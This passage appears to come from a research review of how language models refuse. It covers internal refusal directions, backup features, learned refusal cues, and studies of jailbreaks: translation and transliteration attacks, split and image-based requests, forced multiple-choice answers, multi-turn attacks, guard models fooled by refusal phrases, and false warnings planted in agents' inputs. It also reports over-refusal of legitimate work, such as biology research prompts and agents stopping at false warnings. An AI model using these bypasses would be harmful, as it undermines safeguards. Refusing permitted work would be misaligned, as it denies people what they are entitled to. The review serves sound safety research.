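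For each kind of refusal, Joad and colleagues ranked features by how much more often they were active on refused harmful requests than on answered harmless ones. Adding the top ten features to the activations caused refusal, while adding randomly chosen features had a much weaker effect. The researchers then compared the top 1,000 features for each kind of refusal in Gemma. Depending on the layer, 878 to 893 features appeared on all 11 lists. Others appeared on only one or a few lists, and these matched particular subjects or styles of refusal. The researchers concluded that models combine a shared core of refusal features with a tail of more specific ones.

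The size of that core is uncertain. Most features are inactive on any given input, so a list of 1,000 may include many that hardly distinguish refused requests from answered ones, which could inflate the overlap. A feature can also accompany refusal without causing it. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a feature linked to apologies that was active in 97% of a small model's refusals, but amplifying it never made the model open with an apology. The study tested the effect of only one of the features that made up the refusal direction. That feature produced the opening word of the refusal, and it did have a causal effect.

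### Other directions that control refusal

Averaging activations finds one direction per set of requests. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, instead searched for directions by their effects. They started from a random direction and adjusted it step by step so that adding it would cause refusal, while ablating it would prevent refusal and leave answers to harmless requests unchanged.

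They then looked for whole regions of such directions, which they called concept cones. A cone with basis directions $b_1, \dots, b_N$ contains every combination

$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

except the one in which every $\lambda_i$ is zero. With two basis directions at right angles, the cone is the quarter-plane between them. The search penalised cones in which any of the directions failed to control refusal. It found cones of up to five dimensions in every model tested, although the least effective directions became weaker as the number of dimensions grew. Among Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, the larger ones supported cones with more dimensions.

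The different directions in a cone could still control the same mechanism. The cone's basis directions are at right angles, so ablating one does not immediately change an activation's component along another. But later layers mix these components. When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated one of two perpendicular refusal directions, the activations in later layers also had smaller components along the other.

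They therefore added a stricter requirement, representational independence, under which ablating either direction must leave the activations' similarity to the other unchanged at every layer. The search could only approximate this, but it found several directions that came close. Ablating any one of them removed more refusals than ablating a random direction, although directions found later had weaker effects. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several together removed more refusals than ablating one and, with enough of them, more than ablating the direction found by averaging. If they had all acted on the same mechanism, combining them should have added little.

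A search with so few constraints might find directions that change the output when a researcher intervenes but that the model doesn't use when it reads ordinary text. To check, Wollschläger and colleagues generated strings of text that, when added to a harmful request, moved the activations away from one of the independent directions. The strings bypassed refusal 36% of the time, about as often as ablating the direction did, so someone who can only send text can also manipulate these directions.

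The design may still have made the directions more alike than the model's own mechanisms are. In every search, the program learned from the same sample answers and refusals, which Wollschläger and colleagues had produced with the original averaged direction. They list this as a limitation and suggest that more varied samples might reveal further mechanisms.

### Backup features

Ablation can miss a mechanism that is inactive until another one fails. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, found signs of such backups in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used sparse autoencoders to find features that pointed in nearly the same direction as refusal. They then kept the features whose removal changed how likely the model was to begin its reply with "I", as many refusals do, which left 2,538 in Gemma and 110 in Llama.

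Of these features, 1,656 in Gemma and 77 in Llama were inactive on the requests for which they seemed to matter. Ablating an inactive feature should have no effect, but when Prakash and colleagues ablated only the active ones, the number of harmful requests that got through, out of 861, fell from roughly 280 to 103 in Gemma and from roughly 600 to 372 in Llama. They inferred that removing the active features had switched on the inactive ones, which then restored refusal. They call this a "hydra effect".

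It is less clear what the backups represent. Most of the collected features seemed to respond to programming constructs or punctuation, and only a minority to harm or violence. Removing the full set left about two-thirds of Gemma's refusals in place. But the result weakens two common inferences from ablation. A feature may have been causing refusal even if refusal survives its removal, because a backup can take over. A backup that sustains refusal after an ablation also may not have been active beforehand.

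### Recognising harm and refusing

Refusal involves at least two steps: recognising that a request is harmful and declining it. A direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones could reflect either step. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the steps by studying models' mistakes. For three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, they collected harmful requests that each model had answered and harmless ones it had refused.

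Chat software adds a few fixed tokens between the user's request and the model's reply. When a model wrongly answered a harmful request, its activations at the last token of the request resembled those for other harmful requests, but at the last fixed token they mostly resembled those for requests that the model had answered. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused showed the opposite pattern. The models thus represented harm at the end of the request and refusal slightly later, and sometimes refused a request that they had represented as harmless.

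Zhao and colleagues then computed a direction at each of the two positions and tested them on a task where they should have opposite effects. They gave a model a harmless request, such as how to "kill the lights" in a room, and then asked whether the request could cause harm. The model normally replies "No". Pushing the activations along the harm direction changed the reply to "Certainly" or something similar, while pushing them along the refusal direction still produced "No". The refusal direction made the model decline without making it classify the request as harmful.

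Joad and colleagues found a related pattern in Gemma. They compared harmless requests that the model refused with harmless requests that it answered, so harm could not account for the difference. The resulting direction had an average similarity of only about 0.10 with the direction that separated refused harmful requests from answered harmless ones. Harmless requests gave less stable directions, but a direction that represented refusal alone should have appeared in both comparisons. The usual refusal direction therefore seems to contain much information about harm.

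Zhao and colleagues also found that harm directions varied more between categories of risk than refusal directions did. This suggests that a model recognises different dangers in different ways, but that the tendency to refuse they trigger is more uniform. Training a model to accept harmful requests barely changed its representation of harm, and some jailbreaks weakened refusal while leaving that representation largely intact. A monitor based on this representation could therefore catch harmful requests that the model fails to refuse. The monitor they built performed about as well as, or better than, Llama Guard 3 8B, a dedicated guard model.

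### Refusing for lack of knowledge

A model may also decline because it does not know the answer. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared these refusals with safety refusals, using requests as similar as possible in subject and wording. They wrote 213 groups of four requests. In a typical group, one request is for the phone number of a person who does not exist, and another is for the private number of a real person. The other two are close variants that the model should answer.

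They subtracted the average activation for each answerable variant from the average for its unanswerable or unsafe counterpart, which gave one direction for knowledge and one for safety. Across six models, the similarity between the two directions peaked at 0.70 to 0.79. These peaks are higher than most of the similarities that Joad and colleagues found between safety refusals and other kinds of refusal, perhaps because the matched wording removed differences between datasets.

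The overlap was asymmetrical. Son and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to distinguish requests that call for refusal from answerable ones using the model's activations. A probe trained on safety examples was 80–86% accurate on knowledge examples, but one trained on knowledge examples was only 58–63% accurate on safety examples, where guessing would give 50%. Safety refusals may rely mostly on the shared part of refusal, and knowledge refusals more on something specific to them.

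The two kinds separated sharply only in the last layers. There, the shared direction made words such as "sorry" more likely, and the difference between the two directions separated words about availability from words about law and privacy. Son and colleagues call this "commit-then-specify", meaning that the model first moves towards refusing and then settles on the reason it gives. This would explain why amplifying different directions produced similar amounts of refusal with different explanations. However, their probes could partly distinguish the two kinds in early layers, so the reason does not come entirely after the decision.

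### Refusal in written reasoning

Many newer models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which gives refusal another place to arise. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on 100 harmful requests, all of which it normally refuses. They pushed its activations away from refusal and varied what happened to its reasoning:

| Activations pushed away from refusal? | Written reasoning | Requests answered |
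|---|---|---|
| No | Original | 0% |
| Yes | Original, kept fixed | 39–43% |
| Yes | None | 70% |
| Yes | Written anew during the push | 94% |
| No | Copied from the pushed run | 48% |

With the original reasoning in place, the push worked on fewer than half of the requests. Deleting the reasoning made the push more effective, so the text must have been helping to sustain refusal. The last row shows that reasoning can also weaken refusal. Even after the researchers stopped pushing the activations, the reasoning written during the push was enough to make the model answer 48% of the requests.

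The model computes its reasoning from its activations and then reads that reasoning as input, so the two are not independent causes of refusal. But once the reasoning is written, it keeps its effect when the activations change. Yang and colleagues noticed that ordinary reasoning tended to stress ethical objections, which the altered reasoning left out. They did not test whether those passages caused the refusals, and they studied only one model.

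### One mechanism or several?

The evidence that refusal has a single mechanism comes mainly from experiments that control it. One direction can switch refusal on or off in many models, and directions from quite different requests can cause refusal when amplified. These results do not show how many causes lead to refusal, because several could act through the same point. Similarly, if several smoke detectors share a siren, cutting the siren's wire silences all of them.

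The experiments on recognition support the idea that models detect reasons to refuse in many ways. Models represent harm separately from refusal, they represent different dangers differently, and signals from knowledge refusals transfer poorly to safety refusals. The later steps that produce a refusal seem to overlap much more, but they do not form a single mechanism. Researchers have found several nearly independent directions, backup features and a separate influence from written reasoning, and removing one direction leaves many of Gemma's non-safety refusals intact. These results suggest that a model has many ways of recognising a reason to refuse, and that its ways of acting on it are partly shared and partly duplicated. This account fits the results better than a single mechanism or a set of unrelated ones.

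Training a model to recognise one more form of harmful request may therefore help only with that form. Strengthening the shared part through training could help with more forms, but it could also raise over-refusal, as amplifying the directions did. The right repair for a given bypass depends on which step it disrupts, and the internal evidence alone does not show whether different bypasses disrupt the same step.

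### From small models to frontier systems

Most of these experiments used models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. Arditi and colleagues tested models with up to 72 billion, so control by one direction is not limited to very small models, but their models date from 2024 or earlier. Joad and colleagues make no claim about models with 70 billion parameters or more, where extra or duplicated circuits might separate the directions further. Larger Qwen models support cones with more dimensions, which is consistent with that possibility, but this finding comes from a single model family.

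Experiments on small models show that ordinary refusal training can produce a model in which a single direction controls refusal, and that a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. They don't establish how many such directions a frontier system has, how similar those directions are, or how well its backup mechanisms work. These properties vary even among models of similar size. For example, the same kind of ablation flipped 76% of non-safety refusals in Qwen but 25% in Gemma.

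Outside researchers cannot repeat these experiments on closed frontier models because the companies that sell them do not share the models' activations. Yang and colleagues note that the companies do not release the models' unaltered reasoning either. Ablating a direction inside a model would also not affect a separate classifier, such as the one that screens requests to Opus 5. Developers could repeat the experiments on their own systems and measure separately how each kind of refusal responds.

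## How harmless wording comes to trigger refusal

Some features that trigger refusal have nothing to do with harm. Xue and colleagues describe a training request to "explain the steps" for breaking into an office's locked filing cabinet and stealing sensitive documents. Only the break-in and the theft make the request harmful, but refusal training makes the model more likely to refuse in response to every part of it, including the filing cabinet, the office and the words "explain the steps". If the harmless training requests never mention filing cabinets, the model may then refuse to help an office worker who has lost the key to one. Harmless wording that becomes an activating trigger in this way is a learned refusal cue.

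### Finding the cues

To collect cues, Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o list the harmless events in each harmful training request and then rewrite the request with just enough changes to remove the harm. The example became a request about retrieving documents from an office filing cabinet "legally and securely". They sent each rewritten request back to GPT-4o and tried again if it did not answer.

They then had GPT-4o move these requests away from the originals in three steps. Level 1 changed the wording but kept every object and action, level 2 could drop one object or action, and level 3 could drop any number. The level 3 example is only a question about how to obtain documents safely from an office. They trained an "uncensored" version of Llama 3, which rarely refuses, and measured how often it refused requests from each set. The weight in the table is $\alpha$, the share of the loss in the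 refusal training objective that comes from refusals.

| Harmless requests | Before training | Weight 1 | Weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original cues | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Level 1 | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| Level 2 | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Level 3 | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

With a weight of 0.2, the refusal rate barely changed when requests were reworded but changed substantially when content was removed. The model seems to have associated refusal with the objects and actions in the training requests more than with their exact words. This association also generalized broadly, since the model still refused 45% of the level 3 requests.

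Llama 2, trained with a different method, showed a similar fall in its refusal rate, from 66.9% for the original cues to 31.7% at level 3. Before this training, it had refused 22.2% of the original cues and 3.2% of the level 3 requests, so the rewording had also made the requests look less suspicious. The increase caused by training fell less steeply than the refusal rate, from 45 percentage points to 29.

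Xue and colleagues also compared Llama 2's activations for harmless requests from Koala, a collection of general chat, with its activations for the 5 to 20 cues most similar to each request. The requests that the model refused were closer to the cues than those it answered. This would be expected if the cues cause over-refusal, but the cues keep most of the content of the harmful requests they came from, so the refused requests may simply have been closer to those harmful requests.

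### Why refusal spreads

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, explain the spread by looking at what one training step does. Suppose the step makes a refusal $y$ more likely for a harmful request $x$. For another request $x'$, the probability of the same refusal changes roughly in proportion to the similarity between the two requests:

$$\Delta P(y \mid x') \propto K(x', x), \qquad K(x', x) = \nabla_\theta z(x')\,\nabla_\theta z(x)^{\top}$$

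Here $z(x)$ lists the model's score for each possible first token of its reply, and $\nabla_\theta z(x)$ describes how those scores depend on each of the model's weights. $K$ is large when the scores for both requests depend on the same weights in the same way, because changing those weights then changes the scores for both.

Lu and colleagues tracked the size of $K$ during refusal training for 25 harmful requests, 25 harmless ones that looked similar and 25 ordinary ones. The similarity between the harmful requests and their lookalikes stayed high throughout, so refusal of both rose together. Training also affected ordinary requests somewhat. Partway through, a small Qwen model had about a 10% chance of refusing to describe how a hurricane forms, although its most likely reply was rarely a refusal at that point.

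### XSTest and single words

The best-known test for this problem is *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), which has 250 harmless questions of ten types. Some use an alarming word in an innocent sense, such as "killing" a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. Others ask about violence in video games, ask for the definition of a crime or mention a historical atrocity. The test also has 200 harmful questions, made by editing the harmless ones as little as possible, so that a model cannot do well by answering everything.

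With Meta's original system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the harmless questions and partly refused another 22%. It refused 24 of the 25 questions set in a safe context such as a game, often while acknowledging that context. Without the system prompt, it fully refused 14% of the harmless questions. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%, mostly questions about fictional characters' private details.

Röttger and colleagues attributed the failures to "lexical overfitting", in which a model relies too heavily on particular words and too little on the meaning of the whole sentence. They suggested that words like "killing" had appeared mostly in harmful requests during Llama 2's safety training, but could not check because Meta had not published the data. They also warned that a model with a good score on their test may still have the problem, since the test questions are short, in English and without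 any earlier conversation.

Current production models refuse very few XSTest questions, and Jordan describes the older over-refusal tests as close to saturated. Jordan also found that topic words alone do not explain these models' refusals. He took 265 requests that a model refused on some attempts and answered on others, all of which asked for something usable, such as instructions or code. When he rewrote them to ask for an explanation of the same topic, the models answered 263 every time.

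Over-refusal is still common in some fields, however. In *RefusalBench* (2026), three frontier models refused more than half of the biology prompts written to be legitimate research requests. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of these harmless prompts but only 51.9% of the borderline ones, which is hard to explain if its refusals track risk.

In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) tested eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters by adding one alarming word, unrelated to the request, to the end of 130 prompts that all eight had answered. Refusal rates rose by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. One model refused more often even on prompts where it could reliably identify the out-of-place word in a separate chat.

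A request's own words can also affect whether a model refuses it. In harmless prompts that a model had refused, replacing one influential word with a synonym lowered refusal by 3 to 28 points. Replacing a word with little influence changed it by at most 2 points.

Zhang and colleagues traced the effect inside one of the models. At the alarming word, the change in activations was mostly specific to that word and barely predicted refusal. Just before the reply, the changes caused by 21 of 24 alarming words pointed in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities of 0.82 to 0.96 to their average. This matches the earlier evidence that models detect different reasons to refuse separately but produce refusals through partly shared steps. The study did not test whether safety training creates this sensitivity.

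### How the refusals are worded

The replies in the training data also affect which cues a model learns. Refusals in safety datasets usually consist of a stock statement declining the request, followed by a reason. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) varied these two parts while keeping the same 256 harmful training requests. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B. The last column uses harmful requests from the MaliciousInstruct test set.

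| Refusals in the training data | Harmless XSTest questions answered | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Stock statement and reason | 39% | 2% |
| Stock statement only | 48% | 2% |
| Fixed polite opening and reason | 44% | 4% |
| 15 different statements and reason | 55% | 2% |
| Reason only | 71% | 6% |
| Reason that names the requested act | 80% | 5% |

The polite opening only thanked the user for asking, but it did nearly as much damage as a stock refusal, so the problem seems to be the repetition as well as the act of declining. A model can learn to produce a fixed opening whenever it detects almost any feature the harmful requests share, but it has to use the part of the request that describes the requested act to write a reason that names that act.

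Kim and Kim found some support for this by checking which words in a harmless question most affected the start of the reply. For 78 of the 79 XSTest questions, the model trained on reasons alone relied mainly on words that carried the question's meaning. The model trained on statements and reasons did so for only 7 questions and usually relied on a risky-sounding or uninformative word instead.

Dropping the stock statement did not noticeably weaken the safeguard against bypasses. Across four collections of harmful requests, including disguised ones, the model trained on reasons alone complied with 20% on average, compared with 21% for the model trained on both the reasons and the statement. However, compliance with undisguised requests rose slightly, as the table shows, which suggests that the change does weaken the safeguard somewhat.

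### Guard models misled by refusal phrases

Guard models can learn a cue with the opposite effect. When a guard model screens a chat model's replies, a refusal normally indicates that the reply is safe. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found 10,651 refusals among the replies to harmful prompts in WildGuardMix, a dataset for training such guards, all labeled "unharmful". Training on these examples doesn't teach a guard that a reply can contain a refusal and still give harmful help.

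They tested this by inserting refusal phrases into harmful replies without changing the harmful content. For WildGuard-7B, which was trained on this dataset, at least one of three phrases placed at the start of the reply changed the verdict from harmful to harmless in 37.7% of cases. Three unrelated control sentences did so in 0.7%. Across nine guards from six families, smaller models were generally more vulnerable.

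Two guards trained on data derived from Aegis2, which contains more varied safe replies, failed in about 5% of cases, close to their failure rates with the control sentences. The guards also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that the varied data caused the difference, but it fits Kim and Kim's results with varied refusals.

### Agents that stop at false warnings

An attacker can also use an activating trigger to make a system refuse legitimate work. In *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, Xiao (2026) placed false warnings in material that AI agents read while using software tools to carry out tasks. The warnings came from untrusted sources, and the official records did not support them. Xiao counted how often an agent completed the original task but failed the version with the warning, across 51 pairs of tasks.

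| Agent's model | Ordinary instructions | Instructions to put caution first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% |

Gemini completed 96% of the tasks without warnings under both sets of instructions, so a developer who tested only those tasks would not have noticed the problem.

It is less clear that particular words were responsible. Xiao described the same real restriction both as an explicit warning and as plain facts. In seven document tasks, DeepSeek stopped every time when given the warning and never when given the facts, but in seven publishing tasks the wording made no difference. The warning also stated more directly that the agent must not proceed, so the agents may have been responding to an instruction rather than to alarming words.

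The agents completed more tasks when told to check warnings against official records than under the caution-first instructions. In 15 document tasks with false warnings, completion rose from 13% to 100% for Gemini, from 27% to 100% for DeepSeek and from 33% to 73% for GPT-5.4. With this change, agents still respond to warnings, but their response depends on evidence. It works only if an attacker cannot alter the records.

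### What removing a cue changes

A developer can try to remove a cue by training the model to answer harmless requests that contain it. Xue and colleagues did this with 248 examples built from their cues, in place of about 22,000 general ones from Alpaca, a common instruction dataset. The results for Llama 3 were as follows:

| Share of requests | Before refusal training | With general examples | With matched examples |
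|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Database questions refused | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| General chat (Koala) refused | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Hard over-refusal set (OR-Bench) refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful requests (SORRY-Bench) answered | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The matched examples greatly reduced over-refusal, most of all on maths and database questions, which look least like harmful requests. Xue and colleagues write that models refused less often after training than before it, but their tables show this in only 2 of 20 comparisons, neither in this experiment. They counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, which can miscount unusual replies.

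The model trained on general examples may also be an unusually weak baseline. Lu and colleagues trained Llama 3 on a similar mix, with 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 refusals, and it declined only 41% of the OR-Bench set, compared with the 59% that Xue and colleagues reached with matched examples. However, the two studies started from different versions of Llama 3.

Training on harmless requests only loosely related to the original cues did little to weaken those cues. When Xue and colleagues built the harmless examples from level 2 rewordings, the model refused 54.6% of the Koala requests, and with level 3 rewordings it refused 60.3%, about as many as with the general examples.

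Kim and Kim's experiment with five keywords also suggests that cues are fairly separate. They started with training data that gave only reasons, then added a stock refusal statement to the replies for harmful requests containing one keyword. They repeated this for each keyword and tested every model on 50 harmless questions per keyword. The table gives the share of those questions the models answered.

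| Keyword in the question | No statements | Statement tied to this keyword | Statement tied to another keyword |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 80% | 70% | 80–86% |
| Kill | 82% | 76% | 80–86% |
| Money | 60% | 36% | 42% |
| Steal | 64% | 52% | 64–70% |
| Shoot | 88% | 72% | 88–90% |

For four of the keywords, the statement tied to that word lowered the share of questions answered by 6 to 16 percentage points, while statements tied to other words lowered it by at most 2. Questions about money were the exception, since a statement tied to any of the keywords made the model refuse more of them. These experiments added cues to separate models instead of removing them from a single model, and a six-point difference is only three questions. Still, they give little reason to expect that unlearning one keyword would stop the others from triggering refusal.

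A repair can work on more inputs when it targets a component they share. Feng and colleagues used refusal phrases at the start of replies to find the parts of each guard model that made it trust such phrases, then switched those parts off. Across seven guards, the average failure rate fell from 16.4% to 3.4% for phrases at the start of a reply and from 12.2% to 2.8% for phrases at the end, which the search had not used. The guards remained about as good at recognising real refusals, and on average they caught slightly more harmful replies. But these phrases were all versions of one cue, so the result does not show that the same repair would stop unrelated cues from causing failures.

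Harmless wording helps trigger correct refusals as well as mistaken ones, so removing a cue can let more harmful requests through. If several signals add up to a refusal, a harmful request that barely crosses the threshold may fall below it when one signal is removed. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the most influential word in harmful prompts with a milder synonym, refusal fell by 8 to 23 points, although the harmfulness of the replies, as scored by a guard model, rose by at most 0.04. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) reports that methods for making models disregard such words can also reduce refusal of unsafe requests, particularly in older models.

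The matched examples increased the share of harmful requests that the model answered, and the size of the increase depended on the training method. In Xue and colleagues' main experiment, the share rose by about 7 percentage points. When they used reinforcement learning instead, it rose by 17 points, from 8.2% to 25.3%.

Lu and colleagues taught the model to distinguish harmful requests from harmless lookalikes before teaching it to refuse. They first trained it to give the two kinds of request different activations in a middle layer, which lowered the similarity $K$ between them. After ordinary refusal training, Llama 3 answered 85% of the OR-Bench set, up from 59%, while the share of safe replies to harmful requests fell slightly, from 93% to 91%. Adding the same lookalikes to the refusal training instead left the OR-Bench figure at 59% and lowered safety just as much. The extra stage also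 reduced scores on some general knowledge tests, by up to 6 points for Llama 3.

Training a model to unlearn one harmless cue for refusal mainly reduces mistaken refusals of requests close to that cue. Most other harmless cues still trigger refusal, and the model usually becomes somewhat less likely to refuse harmful requests. This drop is smaller when the model has another way to recognise the harm.

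## The same harmful request in different forms

A model can refuse a harmless request because it contains alarming words, or answer a harmful one because its form is unusual. To measure the effect of form, researchers write the same harmful request in several versions and compare the replies. If a model refuses one version and answers another, the difference can't come from what the user wants, but it can come from how well the model understands each version.

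### Splitting, picturing and translating a request

In *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025) set a strict standard for such comparisons: a safe reply to one version of a request should guarantee a safe reply to every version with the same meaning. They describe their study as the first to compare single messages with conversations while holding the meaning constant, though the models they tested, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, are now old.

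In one experiment, researchers asked models to carry out harmful instructions and reply in a simple cipher, Welsh or Tamil. They sent each instruction either as one message or with the same text split across several. They fixed the user's messages in advance, so the attacker could not adapt to the model's replies.

On average, splitting made little difference, with attacks succeeding 21.0% of the time as single messages and 24.1% when split. But often only one of the two versions worked. Of the successful attacks on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only when split and 8.3% only as a single message. Whether splitting raised or lowered the success rate could also depend on the language of the reply. Against Claude 3 Opus, splitting raised the rate from 10% to 21% for replies in cipher and lowered it from 36% to 10% for replies in Tamil. Against GPT-4, it lowered the rate for Welsh replies from 58%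 to 4%.

In another experiment, Broomfield and colleagues turned 500 harmful instructions into images of text, with the words either together in one image or spread over several. The attacks succeeded 28.4% of the time with several images and 16.4% with one, although single-image attacks worked better against Gemini 1.5 Flash. The same instructions in plain English text succeeded no more than 10% of the time against any model. These rates are on the high side because the researchers counted an attack as successful if the judge gave it any score above zero in any run.

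Translation had less consistent effects. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 10% of the English instructions, 24% of the Welsh ones and 8% of the Tamil ones, while two Gemini models gave none in Welsh or Tamil. Pictures of translated text succeeded 8.6% of the time, compared with 22.4% for pictures of English text. This difference is weak evidence about the safeguard, because the models understood only 2.8% of the translated instructions when they were shown as pictures.

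Broomfield and colleagues also tried having GPT-4o first restate each input as a plain English instruction. If it refused the restated version, the user got that refusal. Otherwise, the model answered the original. The success rate of the two kinds of picture attack that had worked best against GPT-4o fell from 44% to 6%, while over-refusal rose only from 13% to 17%. The model could evidently recognise that it should refuse most of these requests, but did not do so when they arrived as pictures.

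An unusual form can also be an activating trigger. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 69% of harmless requests in these picture formats.

### Eighteen languages

Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, studied language more systematically. They paired each of 385 harmful requests with a harmless one of the same structure and length, and produced both in 18 languages and four forms:

- plain translation of the whole request
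- code-switching, which translates only the words that make the request harmful and leaves the rest in English
- transliteration, which translates the request and then spells it in a different script
- round-trip translation, which goes into the language, back to English and into the language again

They sent these 55,440 prompts to three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Aya Expanse, which is designed for multilingual use. They sorted the languages into four tiers by how much training text exists, from English and French at the top to Yoruba, Zulu and Scottish Gaelic at the bottom.

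Plain translation succeeded much more often in languages with less training text. Against Llama, the average success rate was about 8% in the top tier and over 70% in the bottom two. Round-trip translation succeeded even more often in some middle-tier languages. In Hindi, it raised the success rate against Llama from 15% to 48%, perhaps because the repeated translation changed the phrasing.

Code-switching and transliteration did not follow this pattern. Code-switching worked moderately well in every tier, and with Yoruba words it succeeded 82% of the time against Llama. Transliteration worked best for widely used languages that have their own scripts, such as Korean, where it succeeded 99% of the time against Llama. A developer who ranked languages by their risk under plain translation would have missed the risk from transliterated Korean, because Korean is in the second-highest tier.

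For languages that already use Latin letters, transliteration hardly ever worked. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that the script determines the effect, but some of the numbers are puzzling. Scottish Gaelic already uses Latin letters, so the conversion should change little, yet its success rate against Qwen fell from 90% to 0%. The conversion may have damaged the text in some other way.

The very high rates also warrant caution, because Ifebi and colleagues counted a success whenever the judge, a guard model, did not classify the reply as a refusal. They removed replies that were very short, garbled or in the wrong language, but a fluent reply that misunderstood the request would still count as a success.

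To see where refusal failed inside the models, they then trained a probe for each language to distinguish the harmful requests from their harmless twins using the model's activations. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen harmful request above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

For plain translations in the top three tiers, the probes scored at least 0.85. In the third tier, which includes Hindi and Swahili, the models often answered harmful requests even though their activations contained information about the harm. Ifebi and colleagues attribute this to a weak connection between the harm signal and refusal, because the signal pointed in a different direction than in English and too little of it lay along the refusal direction. In the bottom tier, the signal itself faded, and the probes for Yoruba and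 Zulu approached 0.5 in the later layers.

These are two different failures, although the model doesn't refuse in either case. The evidence for the first is incomplete, because a probe can find information that the model never uses. The second gives another reason to doubt the success rates. If Llama could barely distinguish harmful Yoruba requests from harmless ones, it may not have understood them well enough to give useful help, so its 100% success rate in Yoruba may include useless replies.

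### When the answer has to be a letter

The form of the answer can matter as much as the form of the question. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* starts from WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The researchers made an open-ended version of each question by removing the answer options and, where necessary, rewording the question to stand alone. They put each open-ended question to Llama-3.1-8B ten times and to Qwen3-8B eight times.

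Llama refused about 10% of the time and Qwen about 1%. In multiple-choice form, both models picked a letter almost every time, including on questions that Llama usually refused in open form. They were also about as accurate on those questions as on the others, so the refusals did not come from a lack of knowledge.

The instruction to reply only with a letter mattered more than the options themselves. On questions that Llama usually refused in open form, the probability that it would begin its reply with "I", as nearly all its refusals do, was still about 50% when it saw the options. Adding the instruction reduced this to about 5%, while a sentence that only introduced the question as multiple choice left it between 34% and 52%. This resembles the failure mode that Wei and colleagues called competing objectives.

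Llama's activations showed the same effect. For questions it usually refused, the cosine similarity with the refusal direction was 0.11 to 0.12 in open form and about 0.035 in multiple-choice form. Ordinary harmless requests scored about 0.03 and openly harmful ones about 0.34.

The researchers then switched off the ten attention heads that did most to promote the answer letters. Attention heads are parts of the network that move information between tokens. The probability that the model would begin with a refusal rose from under 1% to about 5%, while switching off random heads had almost no effect. Choosing a letter therefore seems to suppress refusal, but these ten heads account for only a small part of the effect. In Qwen, switching off the corresponding heads did not restore refusal, and the difference in similarity was weak.

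The two versions are also slightly different requests. An answer letter helps the user less than a written explanation does, so answering the multiple-choice version may do less harm. But a high score on a multiple-choice test shows that a model knows the material, and is weak evidence of whether it would refuse to explain it.

### One message or a conversation

Attackers can respond to a refusal by rephrasing the request or approaching it gradually. In *Proprietary Problems*, a study for Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models from five companies. They sent each model 2,006 single-turn prompts and about 470 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. The table shows nine of the models.

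| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |

Amazon's Nova 2 Lite and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast (without reasoning) looked equally weak against single prompts. But among all 15 models, multi-turn attacks succeeded least often against Nova 2 Lite and most often against Grok. Although Gemini 3 Pro looked safer than Nova 2 Lite on single prompts, multi-turn attacks succeeded about nine times as often against Gemini.

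Turning on reasoning halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks on Grok. The type of attack mattered less than the model. Averaged across all 15 models, success rates ranged from 20.0% for gradual escalation to 29.9% for role-play. For each of the five main strategies, however, the rates for the most and least vulnerable models differed by at least 79 percentage points.

Cisco sells security products for AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in finding that models need more protection. It ran an earlier study of eight open-weight models on its own proprietary testing platform, according to Hackread's *Cisco Report Warns of Major Security Gaps in Open-Weight AI Models*. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* reports that multi-turn attacks in that study succeeded two to ten times as often as single prompts. The newer study fits Cisco's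 commercial interest less neatly, since all three Nova models did better in conversations.

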